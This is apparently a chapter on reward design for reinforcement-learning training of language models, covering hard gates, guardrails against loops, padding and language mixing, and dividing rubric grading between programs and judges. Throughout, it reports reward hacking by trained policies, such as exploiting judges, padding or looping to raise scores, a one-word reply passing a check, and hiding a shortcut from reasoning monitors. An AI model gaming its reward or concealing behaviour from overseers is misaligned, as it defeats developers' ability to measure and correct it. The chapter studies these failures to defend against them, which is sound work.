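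*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns against normalising every reward alongside correctness. It records four GDPO-style runs, none of which beat a baseline that combined its rewards into one number and used a gate. The evidence is limited because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory at about step 213. The run closest to standard GDPO used five rewards, and *What Broke & Why* attributes its failure to dilution of the correctness signal. In such a run with equal weights, normalisation puts every reward on the same scale, so correctness is only one of five equal terms.

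## Checks as hard gates

When a check is an additive reward term, the policy can make up for failing it by scoring higher on other terms. A hard gate prevents this because the rest of the reward counts only if the check passes.

### Five ways to write a gate

In this table, g is 1 if an output passes the gating checks and 0 if it fails, and Q is the rest of the reward. P is a primary reward, S is a secondary reward, and t is a threshold.

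| Form | Reward |
|---|---|
| Zeroing | Q if g = 1, otherwise 0 |
| Flooring | Q if g = 1, otherwise a fixed low value |
| Conditional secondary reward | P + S if P ≥ t, otherwise P |
| Multiplication | R_1 · R_2 · … · R_n |
| Ranking | position in the group, ordered by checks passed and then by Q |

*Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a gate that zeroes the reward of any response in the wrong format. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which trains models to assign diagnosis-related group codes to hospital stays, uses a floor of −2 for format errors, and the program grades the group code only if the format is right. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a gate with an additive term. Correct format adds a fixed amount to the reward, incorrect format subtracts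 the same amount, and the final answer counts only if the format is correct.

*SAIL-RL* (2025), a training method for models that read images, multiplies three scores. They measure whether the model was right to reason at length or answer directly, how good its reasoning was, and whether the answer was correct:

R = 0.9 · (R_judge · R_think · R_answer) + 0.1 · R_format

The product works like a logical AND, so a correct guess on a hard problem earns nothing from the product if the model skipped the reasoning. The format term is outside the product, so a rollout can still earn 0.1 when the product is zero.

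Ranking is close to an additive reward with a very large weight on the checks. In OpenRS, once γ is above 2, rollouts are ordered by the number of checks they pass, and the judge's score s only breaks ties.

### Format gates and correctness gates

A gate's effect depends heavily on which requirement controls which reward. In *Magistral*, format controls access to the reward for correctness. Grading proceeds in this order:

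1. The response must contain exactly one tagged reasoning section, at the start. A mathematical answer must be in a box, and code must be in a marked block that names the programming language. Any violation gives a reward of 0 and ends the grading.
2. A response in the right format gets 0.1.
3. A correct answer adds 0.9. For code, this means passing 20 randomly chosen tests, which are the same for every rollout in the group.
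4. A response that nears or exceeds the maximum length loses up to 0.1. One that keeps to the language of the problem gains 0.1.

A format gate is needed partly because the checker can't compare an answer it can't find. It also saves computation, because code from badly formatted responses is never compiled or run. Once every rollout in a group has the right format, only the other rewards can distinguish them.

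A correctness gate gives an easier reward, such as one for brevity, only to correct answers. Liu and colleagues recommend this when a policy would otherwise maximise the easier reward first. With the gate, the easier reward only affects how correct answers rank against each other, and it has no effect on problems the policy can't yet solve.

A format gate is unlikely to block learning for long, because a policy can usually learn a format from a few examples or a short stage of fine-tuning. A correctness gate on the entire reward could block learning for the whole run, as could an exact-match reward used alone. This is why most correctness gates control only the secondary terms.

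### The four rollouts behind a gate

In the earlier additive example, the two rollouts that broke the instruction had the highest judge scores. This table applies three gates to the same group. For ranking, the reward runs from 3 for first place to 0 for last.

| Rollout | s | Check | Zeroed | Advantage | Floor of −2 | Advantage | Ranked | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | fail | 0 | −0.23 | −2 | −0.98 | 1 | −0.45 |
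| 2 | 0.4 | pass | 0.4 | +1.61 | 0.4 | +1.26 | 3 | +1.34 |
| 3 | −0.2 | pass | −0.2 | −1.15 | −0.2 | +0.70 | 2 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | fail | 0 | −0.23 | −2 | −0.98 | 0 | −1.34 |

Rollout 2 ranks first under all three, but zeroing puts rollout 3 last. Rollout 3 followed the instruction and scored −0.2, while the two rollouts that broke the instruction scored 0. Training would push the policy away from rollout 3 more strongly than from either violation, so the policy would get a higher reward by failing the check whenever its answer would otherwise score below 0.

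A gate can rank a failing output above a passing one if the passing output can score below the floor set for failures. This would be common with OpenRS scores, because s compares each rollout with another from the same group and gives the weaker one a negative score. Multiplying the score by zero when a check fails has the same problem, since the failing output gets zero, which is higher than a negative score. A developer can avoid this by setting the floor at or below the lowest score that a passing output can get. In the hospital-coding rewards, an invalid code scores −1.5, so a format error at −2 is always worse. In *Magistral*, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1, but the full length penalty reduces it to 0, the same score as a format failure.

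Shifting and rescaling s to lie between 0 and 1 before zeroing would give the same advantages as the floor of −2. A much lower floor would weaken the training signal about which of the two compliant answers was better written. At −10, rollouts 2 and 3 would get +1.06 and +0.94, a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.56, because the large penalty would account for most of the standard deviation used to normalize the advantages.

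Ranking is the only one of the three that separates rollouts 1 and 4. If every answer in a group fails the check, ranking would still train the policy to prefer the better-written one. That keeps training going, but it reinforces an answer that violates the check.

Gates also increase the effect of errors in the checks. A false negative lowers an output's reward by 2γ in the additive reward, but a gate reduces the whole reward to zero. The chance of a wrongful rejection grows with the number of checks an output has to pass. If each of ten checks wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, and the errors are independent, the gate gives zero reward to about 40% of the outputs that meet all ten requirements.

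### When every rollout fails

If all the rollouts in a group fail a gate, they get the same reward and the group yields no update. For a group of G rollouts that each pass with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts and a single check that 80% of them pass, it almost never happens. But a gate that requires several checks at once has a much lower pass rate. The figures below assume that each check has a pass rate of 80% and that the results are independent:

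| Checks in the gate | Rollouts that pass all of them | Groups with no passing rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |

With ten checks, the gate would discard 40% of the groups, although a typical rollout in those groups passes most of the checks. An additive reward would still distinguish a rollout that passes nine checks from one that passes six.

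One remedy is to choose problems that the policy can sometimes solve. For *Magistral*, Mistral started with about 699,000 mathematics problems and cut them to 501,000 by removing incomplete or uncheckable ones. It then sampled 16 solutions to each problem from an earlier model and removed those the model never solved or solved too often. Filtering with this weaker model alone would have removed many difficult but solvable problems, so Mistral trained a stronger model on the remainder and used it to filter the original set again, which left 38,000 problems. During training, Mistral also dropped any group whose rewards were all equal. This keeps such groups from diluting a batch, but it doesn't help the policy learn from them.

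Another remedy is partial credit inside the gate. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) replaces a pass/fail format test with a score. Each of six required tags adds 0.5 if it appears exactly once and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. Putting the sections in the right order adds 1 point, and further points depend on how the response starts and ends. A response that leaves out one closing tag gets 2 of the 3 points for tags, so GRPO can assign it a higher advantage than a response with no tags.

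If some rollouts in a group pass the verifier and others fail, *VeriGate* (2026) trains with the ordinary GRPO advantages. If all of them fail, it instead uses normalised scores from a process reward model, a network that grades the individual steps of a solution. This recovers an update from each failed group, but the update favours the wrong solutions whose steps score highest, so the method depends on the process reward model being hard to exploit.

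Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that a gate on a very hard task can bring back the problem of a run that starts with no reward. Verma suggests fine-tuning on example solutions first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks and raising the difficulty. A developer can check for this risk before training by sampling a few groups of rollouts for each prompt and counting the groups in which none pass.

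### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues tested a correctness gate on the mathematics task where lowering the weight of the length reward had done little. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B again, this time giving the length reward only to correct answers within the 4,000-token limit. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Measure | GRPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO | GDPO, gated |
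|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | accuracy | 50.2 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |
| | over the limit | 2.1 | 29.2 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| AMC | accuracy | 83.8 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| | over the limit | 0.6 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| MATH | accuracy | 94.1 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| | over the limit | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Minerva | accuracy | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 53.4 |
| | over the limit | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
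| Olympiad | accuracy | 60.2 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 60.8 |
| | over the limit | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 6.2 |

With GDPO, the gate raised accuracy by 4.6 points on AIME, the hardest of these tests, and by an average of 1.4 points across all five. The gated model's AIME score rose from 55.4 before training to 57.7, while neither ungated model improved on 55.4. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on three other tests, and the average barely changed. With both methods, the gated model broke the length limit more often than the ungated one, though still far less often than before training.

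The direction changes because the two rewards score short wrong answers differently. Without the gate, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer each get one point, so GRPO treats them as equally good. The gate reduces the short wrong answer's score to 0. When every answer in a group is wrong, the gated reward gives them all 0, so the pressure to shorten comes only from problems the policy can sometimes solve.

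Gating also made weights more useful. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the gated length reward from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily, whereas the same change to the ungated reward had erratic results. A developer can therefore use the gate to choose which goal comes first and the weight to adjust how much the second goal matters.

### A hard gate compared with a penalty per violation

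Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of a gate made entirely of programmatic checks in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write programs that choose a set of items with the highest total value, where some items gain or lose value when chosen together. The set must also satisfy hard constraints, such as including an item's prerequisites and leaving out items that conflict.

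The reward weighted format at 0.1, code properties such as valid syntax at 0.2, and the value of the selection at 0.7. A simulator counted the constraint violations, and a single violation set the value term to zero. In a comparison run, Massoudi and colleagues instead subtracted a fixed amount for each violation and clipped the result to between 0 and 1. They repeated both versions with three random seeds.

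| Gate on the value term | Solutions with no violation | Average shortfall from the best known value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| Penalty per violation | 57.4% | 43.5% |

Each invalid solution counts as a 100% shortfall, so the 42.6% of solutions that were invalid under the softer rule account for almost all of its 43.5% shortfall. The softer rule therefore made the policy much less reliable at meeting the constraints, but its valid solutions must have been about as good as those from the hard gate.

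A penalty of 1 per violation would have been identical to the hard gate, because the cut-off would have reduced every violating solution to 0. The experiment therefore shows that this penalty was too weak, and a larger one might have worked nearly as well. The hard gate has the advantage of not requiring the developer to find the right penalty size.

The gate rarely left the policy without a signal. Massoudi and colleagues used groups of 64 rollouts, and 85.8% of 1,284 groups contained at least one valid solution. The average number of valid solutions per group rose from 23 early in training to 51 late. If failures had been independent, a pass rate of 23 in 64 would have left practically no group without a valid solution, so the failures must cluster in certain groups. Applying the formula (1 − p)^G to an average pass rate can therefore badly underestimate how many groups will have no valid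 solution. In those groups, the ungated terms for format and code could still separate the rollouts.

Other parts of the reward could undo the gate's effect. When Massoudi and colleagues added a reward based on an oracle's solution, the share of valid solutions fell to 65.3%. They think the noise in this extra reward outweighed the gate and led the model to take risks on high-scoring but invalid solutions. In another test, they changed only how they estimated the scale of the value term, and the share of valid solutions fell to 70.4% and varied widely between seeds.

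### Gates on judges and reward models

A correctness gate can also limit the influence of a judge. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward for both the answer and the reasoning:

R = 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4) if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

Here p is a judge's rating of the reasoning, from 1 to 5. The final questions mostly ask for proofs, which a program can't compare with a stored answer, so the judge also decides whether an answer is correct. This makes the experiment evidence about gates in general but not about programmatic checks. Tu and colleagues compared the gate with a softer version, in which wrong answers could earn some reward, and with a plain weighted sum:

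| Version | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |

Tu and colleagues call the last column the reward-hacking rate. It measures how often a judge favorably rated the reasoning behind a wrong answer, which can happen without any attempt to exploit the judge. The zero may also be partly due to the design, since the hard gate never rewards such reasoning.

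The accuracy figures come from 46 test problems, so the hard gate leads the soft gate by two problems and no gate by three. The hard gate's own results varied by two problems across three training seeds. The three versions rank in the expected order, but the test is too small to establish the size of the difference.

Tu and colleagues sampled two rollouts per problem, so whichever scores higher gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. A correct answer scores at least 0.7. Their rules limit the reasoning score of a wrong answer to 3, which would be worth at most 0.3 in a plain sum with the same weights, so the correct answer wins any mixed pair with or without the gate. The gate matters when both answers are wrong. Without it, the one with the higher reasoning score gets +1, and with it the pair yields no update. *VeriGate* takes the opposite approach and deliberately trains on groups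 like these, treating a plausible failure as worth reinforcing.

In *From Outcomes to Strategies*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) gated a reward model's score. Their policy writes a short strategy before solving a mathematics problem, and the reward model scores the strategy without access to the solution. The score counts only if a program verifies that the final answer is correct. Removing the gate lowered Qwen3-4B's average on four benchmarks from 60.24 to 59.25. All four scores fell, with the largest drop on AIME 2024, from 42.67 to 40.67. Without the gate, accuracy peaked in the second of three passes through the data and then declined, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with reward hacking.

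The difference is about one point and seems to come from single training runs, so its consistency across benchmarks is more persuasive than the size of the difference. The strategy score also helped without the gate, as the ungated model did better than one trained only on correctness and format, which averaged 58.37.

Zhang and colleagues normalise the strategy scores within each group before applying the gate, so a correct answer with a below-average strategy gets a negative term while a wrong answer gets zero. The weights keep this negative term from causing the fault that put rollout 3 last. Correctness has a weight of 0.7 and strategy 0.2, and no score in a group of eight can lie more than 2.65 standard deviations below the average, so a correct answer can lose at most 0.53 of its 0.7.

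### Gates when the score is continuous

A pass/fail check gives a gate a natural boundary, but many rewards have none. Verma trained a search agent whose answers earned an F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words they shared with the reference. Additional rewards covered behaviour such as supporting answers with evidence and avoiding needless searches. When these were simply added together, the reward rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the additional rewards by a gate that opens gradually:

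R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (additional rewards)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The multiplier is 0 for an answer with no words in common with the reference, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking.

Verma favours the gradual gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. This shouldn't matter in GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. Verma's stronger argument is that the gradual gate still gives an almost correct answer some credit for good behaviour, whereas a gate that required an exact match would give it none.

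Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, studied the same choice for length penalties. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the task reward R by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to its group:

R′ = R · S, where S = 1 / (1 + α · length / average length)

The paper proves that multiplying a pass/fail reward R by S is the same as applying a gated penalty, which adds S − 1 to the reward only for correct answers. If R = 0, both give 0. If R = 1, multiplication gives S, and the gated penalty gives 1 + (S − 1), which is also S.

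The two methods separate when R can take any value between 0 and 1. A gate then needs a threshold, and the reward jumps there. Take a response of average length with α = 0.33, the value that Li and colleagues use for mathematics, and a threshold of 0.6:

| Task reward | Penalty gated at 0.6 | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Under the gated penalty, a slightly better response loses more than a third of its reward, because the length penalty applies only to responses above the threshold. The policy would get more reward by staying just below it. A gated bonus doesn't create this incentive, because crossing the threshold can only add reward.

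Li and colleagues tried several thresholds while training chat models with a reward model. With every threshold, training ended with a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and produced responses shorter than the original model's. Multiplication matched GRPO's task reward and kept the length under control. On the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens after training with multiplication, compared with 90.6 and 2,343 tokens after ordinary GRPO.

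They blame the jump at the threshold for the poor results. That may be only part of the explanation, because their chat runs used an α of 0.00133, which makes the jump very small. The gate also applies the full penalty to every response above the threshold, while multiplication reduces the penalty for responses with a lower task reward. This difference could account for some of the excessive shortening.

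The result is relevant to rubric checks that return a bounded score, such as the share of unit tests passed or the overlap between two boxes. To make another reward depend on such a score, a developer can multiply the two instead of choosing a cut-off, as long as neither can be negative. A pass/fail gate is still needed when partly meeting a requirement is useless, as when JSON must load.

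## Catching degenerate outputs

A policy sometimes produces degenerate outputs. It may repeat a sentence until the token limit, answer in one word, or change language halfway through. Users seldom rule these out in their requests because they assume an answer will finish and stay in one language, so the developer has to supply the checks.

### How rewards break the text

A reward model learns mostly from ordinary text, but during training the policy samples many outputs, some of them odd. If the reward model overrates some kind of odd text, GRPO makes that text more likely, and the rising scores look like progress. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which the helpfulness score kept rising while the policy's results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

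Padding is common because many reward models give long answers higher scores. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against a reward model with ordinary GRPO, its answers on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On Arena-Hard, its answers also doubled in length, but its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Some benchmarks may also give longer answers higher scores.

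A judge with a rubric can also favour longer answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something. Extra text can satisfy such criteria and rarely violates them. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered conciseness by 2.91. The rubric-based grader preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. If a reward keeps favouring longer answers, the model's answers eventually reach the token limit and stop mid-sentence.

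Training with programmatic rewards can also degrade a model's writing. Yoon and colleagues report that after IF-RLVR, Qwen3-1.7B's average answer on IFBench shrank from 485 tokens to 152. When asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, the trained model replied "config", which passed the check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained only with rule-based rewards for correctness and format, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. In both cases the reward did not measure a property of the text that users care about, so the policy could change that property without lowering its reward.

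### A cheap check for each failure

| Failure | Check | Legitimate output it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | enough of the n-grams (runs of n words) are different | a song with a refrain |
| Padding | the length is below an upper limit | a full contract, if the limit suits a letter |
| Near-empty answer | the length is above a lower limit | "Canberra", when the question asks for Australia's capital |
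| Truncation | the model ended the text itself, before the token limit | a sound proof that needed more tokens |
| Mixed languages | a classifier finds only the expected language | a French lesson written in English |
| Broken structure | each required tag appears once, in the right order | an answer that explains the tags and quotes one |

To detect truncation, the program can check for the special marker that a model produces when it finishes. This is more reliable than checking for a final full stop, because many complete poems and lists don't end with one, and a truncated answer can happen to stop at the end of a sentence.

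The token limit can be too low. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained with a limit of 32,768 tokens for its first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. When DeepSeek raised the limit, accuracy and response length jumped, which suggests the old limit had been cutting off useful reasoning.

A developer can drop or loosen a check for queries it doesn't suit. For example, they can skip the repetition check for a song request and the minimum length for a question with a one-word answer. Before training, they can also run each check on outputs that people have accepted and count how many it rejects.

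Sampling settings affect these counts too. DeepSeek found that always choosing the most likely token made long reasoning more repetitive, and that in the final training stage, too high a temperature made the text incoherent. A threshold chosen at one temperature may reject too many or too few outputs at another.

### Counting repeated word pairs

The repetition check divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. With n = 2, it counts pairs of neighbouring words. Take a pool notice that has started to loop:

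The pool is open. The pool is open. The pool is open.

The text has 12 words and 11 pairs of adjacent words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Only four pairs are distinct: "the pool", "pool is", "is open" and "open the". The share of distinct pairs is 4/11, or 0.36. The table compares this share with those for a normal sentence and a nursery rhyme.

| Text | Pairs | Different pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
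| The pool is open again and adults pay €4.50. | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| The looping notice | 11 | 4 | 0.36 |
| One verse of "Row, Row, Row Your Boat" | 17 | 14 | 0.82 |
| The same verse three times | 53 | 15 | 0.28 |

A threshold of 0.4 would catch the faulty notice, but it would also reject the rhyme when it is sung three times. No threshold can reject the notice and accept the repeated rhyme, because the rhyme is more repetitive.

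The share also depends on length. Common pairs such as "of the" recur in any long text, so a threshold that suits a paragraph may reject a good report. A long good passage can also hide a loop at the end. Suppose an answer has 400 good words and then repeats a four-word phrase 20 times. If 380 of the first 399 pairs are different, the share is still about 0.80 for the whole answer, but only 0.05 for the last 80 words. Running the check on a moving window of fixed size solves both problems.

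Paraphrased repetition is harder to catch, because a policy that writes the same paragraph five times in slightly different words may pass any test based on exact matches.

### A bonus that rewarded loops

Yoon and colleagues produced loops in a controlled experiment. They wanted to stop IF-RLVR from damaging Qwen3-1.7B's answers, so they added a bonus for text that the frozen starting model considered a likely reply to the request without its constraints:

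R = r + α · exp(ℓ) if r > 0, otherwise 0

Here r is the share of constraints met, ℓ is the average log-probability of the output's tokens, and α is 0.1. The bonus cannot exceed 0.1, which is half of what meeting one of five constraints adds to r.

| Measure on IFBench | Before training | Checks only | Checks and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 22.2 | 41.4 | 36.8 |
| Judged quality, 1–10 | 3.98 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
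| Mean length in tokens | 485 | 152 | 1,677 |
| Average log-probability | −1.50 | −5.91 | −0.68 |
| Share of different two-token sequences | 0.713 | – | 0.177 |

The answers became too short with checks alone, but adding the bonus made them long and repetitive, and the judge rated them even lower. Constraint satisfaction still rose by more than 14 points, so a developer who watched only the constraint checks would have thought the training was working. Outputs averaged 1,677 tokens and the test cut them off at 2,048, so many probably never finished.

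Loops raise the bonus because a model predicts a phrase more confidently each time the phrase recurs. Suppose the first 100 tokens of an answer have an average log-probability of −1.50, and the policy then adds 300 repeated tokens at −0.05. The overall average rises to −0.41, and exp(ℓ) rises from 0.22 to 0.66. This adds only 0.044 to the reward, but when every rollout in a group meets the same constraints, GRPO's normalisation scales the difference up to a full-sized advantage.

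A repetition gate set at 0.4 would have passed a typical output from before training and failed a typical one from after it. Yoon and colleagues didn't test such a gate, and the policy might have learned to limit its repetition just enough to pass. Their remedy, CALIF, withholds the reward from text that is too predictable, and kept the share at 0.698.

The experiment used one small model, and its bonus was neither a judge nor a reward model. It resembles them because a neural network computed the bonus and assigned high scores to text that nobody would want.

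### Penalties for overlong outputs

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has the best-documented guardrail against overlong outputs. Its mathematics reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Training runs usually punish every truncated rollout, but the cut-off text may contain sound reasoning that simply ran out of room. *DAPO* first tried leaving truncated rollouts out of the update, which made training more stable. It then added a graded penalty for a response of L tokens:

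- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if the response exceeds 20,480, the generation limit

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer that barely fits within the length limit gets 0, which is still higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer. With this penalty, a wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one, and the policy has no added reason to shorten answers below 16,384 tokens.

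Ordinary GRPO scored 30 on AIME. Leaving out truncated rollouts raised the score to 36, then changing the clipping rule raised it to 38, and adding the graded penalty raised it to 41. Because each technique was added on top of the previous ones, the penalty might have contributed more or less than three points in a different order.

*DAPO* also gives every token the same weight in training. GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so a token in a 20,000-token rollout has a tenth of the influence of one in a 2,000-token rollout. Long rollouts often contained gibberish and repeated words, which this weighting only weakly discourages. Equal weighting added one point on AIME and made the growth in rollout length healthier.

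Stricter limits can damage good answers. Li and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with training under fixed limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added limit | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |

The limits lowered scores by almost nothing on the easier test and by six to eight points on the harder one, where long answers are more often necessary. Li and colleagues also tried a length penalty that applied at every length. At each weight they tested, the policy quickly shortened its answers and the task reward fell. A penalty against padding can thus push a policy towards answers that are too short, so a lower limit is useful alongside an upper one.

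### Keeping to one language

To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when it trained DeepSeek-R1:

words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 50 of 1,000 words are in another language, the reward is 0.95. Because this term is added to the total reward, a few foreign words reduce the total only slightly. A gate would need a cut-off, and a good answer could fail it because of technical terms or quotations.

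*DeepSeek-R1* compares training with and without the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same with the reward, but programming results were slightly worse. They may have been worse because program code and its vocabulary are mostly English, so a word count may penalise normal technical writing in another language. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the output easier to read.

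A language check has to compare the output's language with the one the user expects. *Think Natively* (2025), which trains a model to reason in several languages, reports that without its consistency reward, accuracy rose but the model answered every question in English. A check that only looked for mixed languages would have passed all those answers.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the released DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages despite the reward, and that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script considerably improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Some switching may therefore help the policy solve problems, particularly in languages with less training data. This is a reason to be stricter about the language of the final answer than that of the reasoning.

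### Guardrails without a control run

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write texts of several thousand words. Before grading, another language model predicted a suitable length range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. Outputs within the range received a length reward of 1. For shorter outputs, the reward was the output's length divided by the lower limit, so a 1,350-word essay received 0.5. For longer outputs, the reward fell steadily towards zero as length increased.

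Wu and colleagues warn that a model can easily reach its length target by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so their format reward penalises overlap in meaning as well as checking the tags. They normalise the length, format and writing-quality scores separately and then average them, so a repetitive text can still recover some of the lost reward by being the right length. A hard gate on repetition would prevent this.

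The trained model did well, with its rating on the developers' own writing benchmark rising from about 200 to over 600 in one setting. But the ablations removed written reasoning and extra pretraining and did not change the rewards, so the results don't show how many loops the repetition penalty prevented.

Studies of other systems also don't isolate the effect of these checks. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero for repetition loops, mixed languages and responses over the length limit, but their ablations concern the model that grades the criteria. Jia and colleagues report no run without the OpenRS guardrail checks, though the failures may have been rare in their training anyway.

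*CARE* (2026) uses a similar veto for rubric criteria that it adds during training to stop reward hacking. It reports that such vetoes worked in earlier rubric-based training, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025).

A developer could run a simple control by training the same policy with and without the guardrail and counting the loops, truncated answers and language switches in each run. People would also have to read a sample of the outputs the guardrail rejected to find any legitimate answers among them.

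### The final answer or the reasoning as well

Many policies generate reasoning before the answer, and a check can run on either part or both. For most requirements in a request, it should run only on the answer. For example, a 138-word pool notice would fail a 150-word limit if the program also counted 900 words of reasoning.

Checks for loops and truncation need to cover the whole output, because a loop in the reasoning can use up the token limit before the answer begins. The reasoning needs a looser repetition threshold, since good reasoning often restates an equation or goes back over a step. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training while accuracy rose. A strict repetition check might have discouraged their use.

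DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It applied its safety reward to both the reasoning and the summary, and its language check to the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues likewise computed likelihood only on the final answers, though they let some of their policies reason first.

Penalising what the reasoning contains can also teach the policy to leave a behaviour out of its reasoning without stopping it. Suppose a developer penalises any reasoning that mentions a shortcut, such as guessing the answer from the examples in the prompt. The policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. In the second case, the developer also loses one way to notice the shortcut. A test for loops or missing tags carries less of this risk because the fault is in the text itself, so removing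 it from the text fixes the problem.

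## Dividing a rubric between programs and a judge

Programs can't grade tone or persuasiveness, and judges make counting mistakes that a few lines of code would avoid. Many systems therefore use both, and the developer has to decide which one grades each criterion.

### Choosing a grader for each criterion

The choice depends on how often each grader is wrong and how much its mistakes cost. To estimate the error rates, a developer can have people label a sample of outputs and run both graders on it. If a share p of outputs meets the criterion, the expected cost of grading one output is

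cost = p · ρ− · c_fail + (1 − p) · ρ+ · c_pass

As before, ρ− is the chance that a good output fails and ρ+ the chance that a bad one passes. c_fail measures how bad the first mistake is, and c_pass how bad the second is.

Suppose a program wrongly fails 20% of good outputs and passes 2% of bad ones, while a judge wrongly fails 5% of good outputs and passes 10% of bad ones. Half of the outputs are good. If both mistakes carry a penalty of 1, the judge is better, with an average penalty of 0.075 per output against the program's 0.11. If the penalty for a false pass rises to 4, the program is better, at 0.14 against the judge's 0.225.

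In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) preferred objective criteria because false passes often do more harm in reinforcement learning than false fails. But false fails are also harmful under a hard gate.

Here is how the choice works out for three common requirements:

| Criterion | Program alone | Judge alone | Better choice |
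|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | exact, once someone has defined a word | has to count while reading | program |
| Formal tone | can search for contractions and slang | can assess the whole text | judge |
| Mentions three causes | can count list items | can recognise a cause, but may miscount | judge lists the causes, program counts them |

A program that checks the word limit is likely to make errors only near the limit, where two ways of counting disagree. A program that checks tone by searching for contractions and slang would pass "Read the instructions before you waste my time again" and fail a formal report that quotes a witness saying "don't". A policy trained on that check could learn to write "do not" instead of "don't" without becoming less rude.

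The third criterion needs both graders. Suppose a user asks for three causes of a pool's closure. A program that counts bullet points would accept three bullets that all give the cost of repairs, and it would reject a good paragraph without bullets. A judge could instead list the distinct causes and a program could count them, though the count would still be wrong if the judge split one cause into two. Someone also has to decide whether a fourth cause is allowed.

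Some systems specify this division in a prompt. Peng and colleagues prompted a model to assign word counts, paragraph counts and keywords to code, and tone, genre, language and structure to a judge. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, let their judge run Python to check counts, forbidden terms, arithmetic and the validity of structured formats, but not clarity or creativity. The two prompts treat structure differently, probably because the word can mean either valid JSON, which a parser can check, or a well-organised argument.

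### Why counting should go to code

Jia and colleagues tested OpenRS with several judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for graders. Each item has one good response and several worse ones, and OpenRS had to prefer the good response to all the others. Mathematics scores barely depended on the judge, but scores on precise instruction following did:

| Judge | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
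|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.7% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
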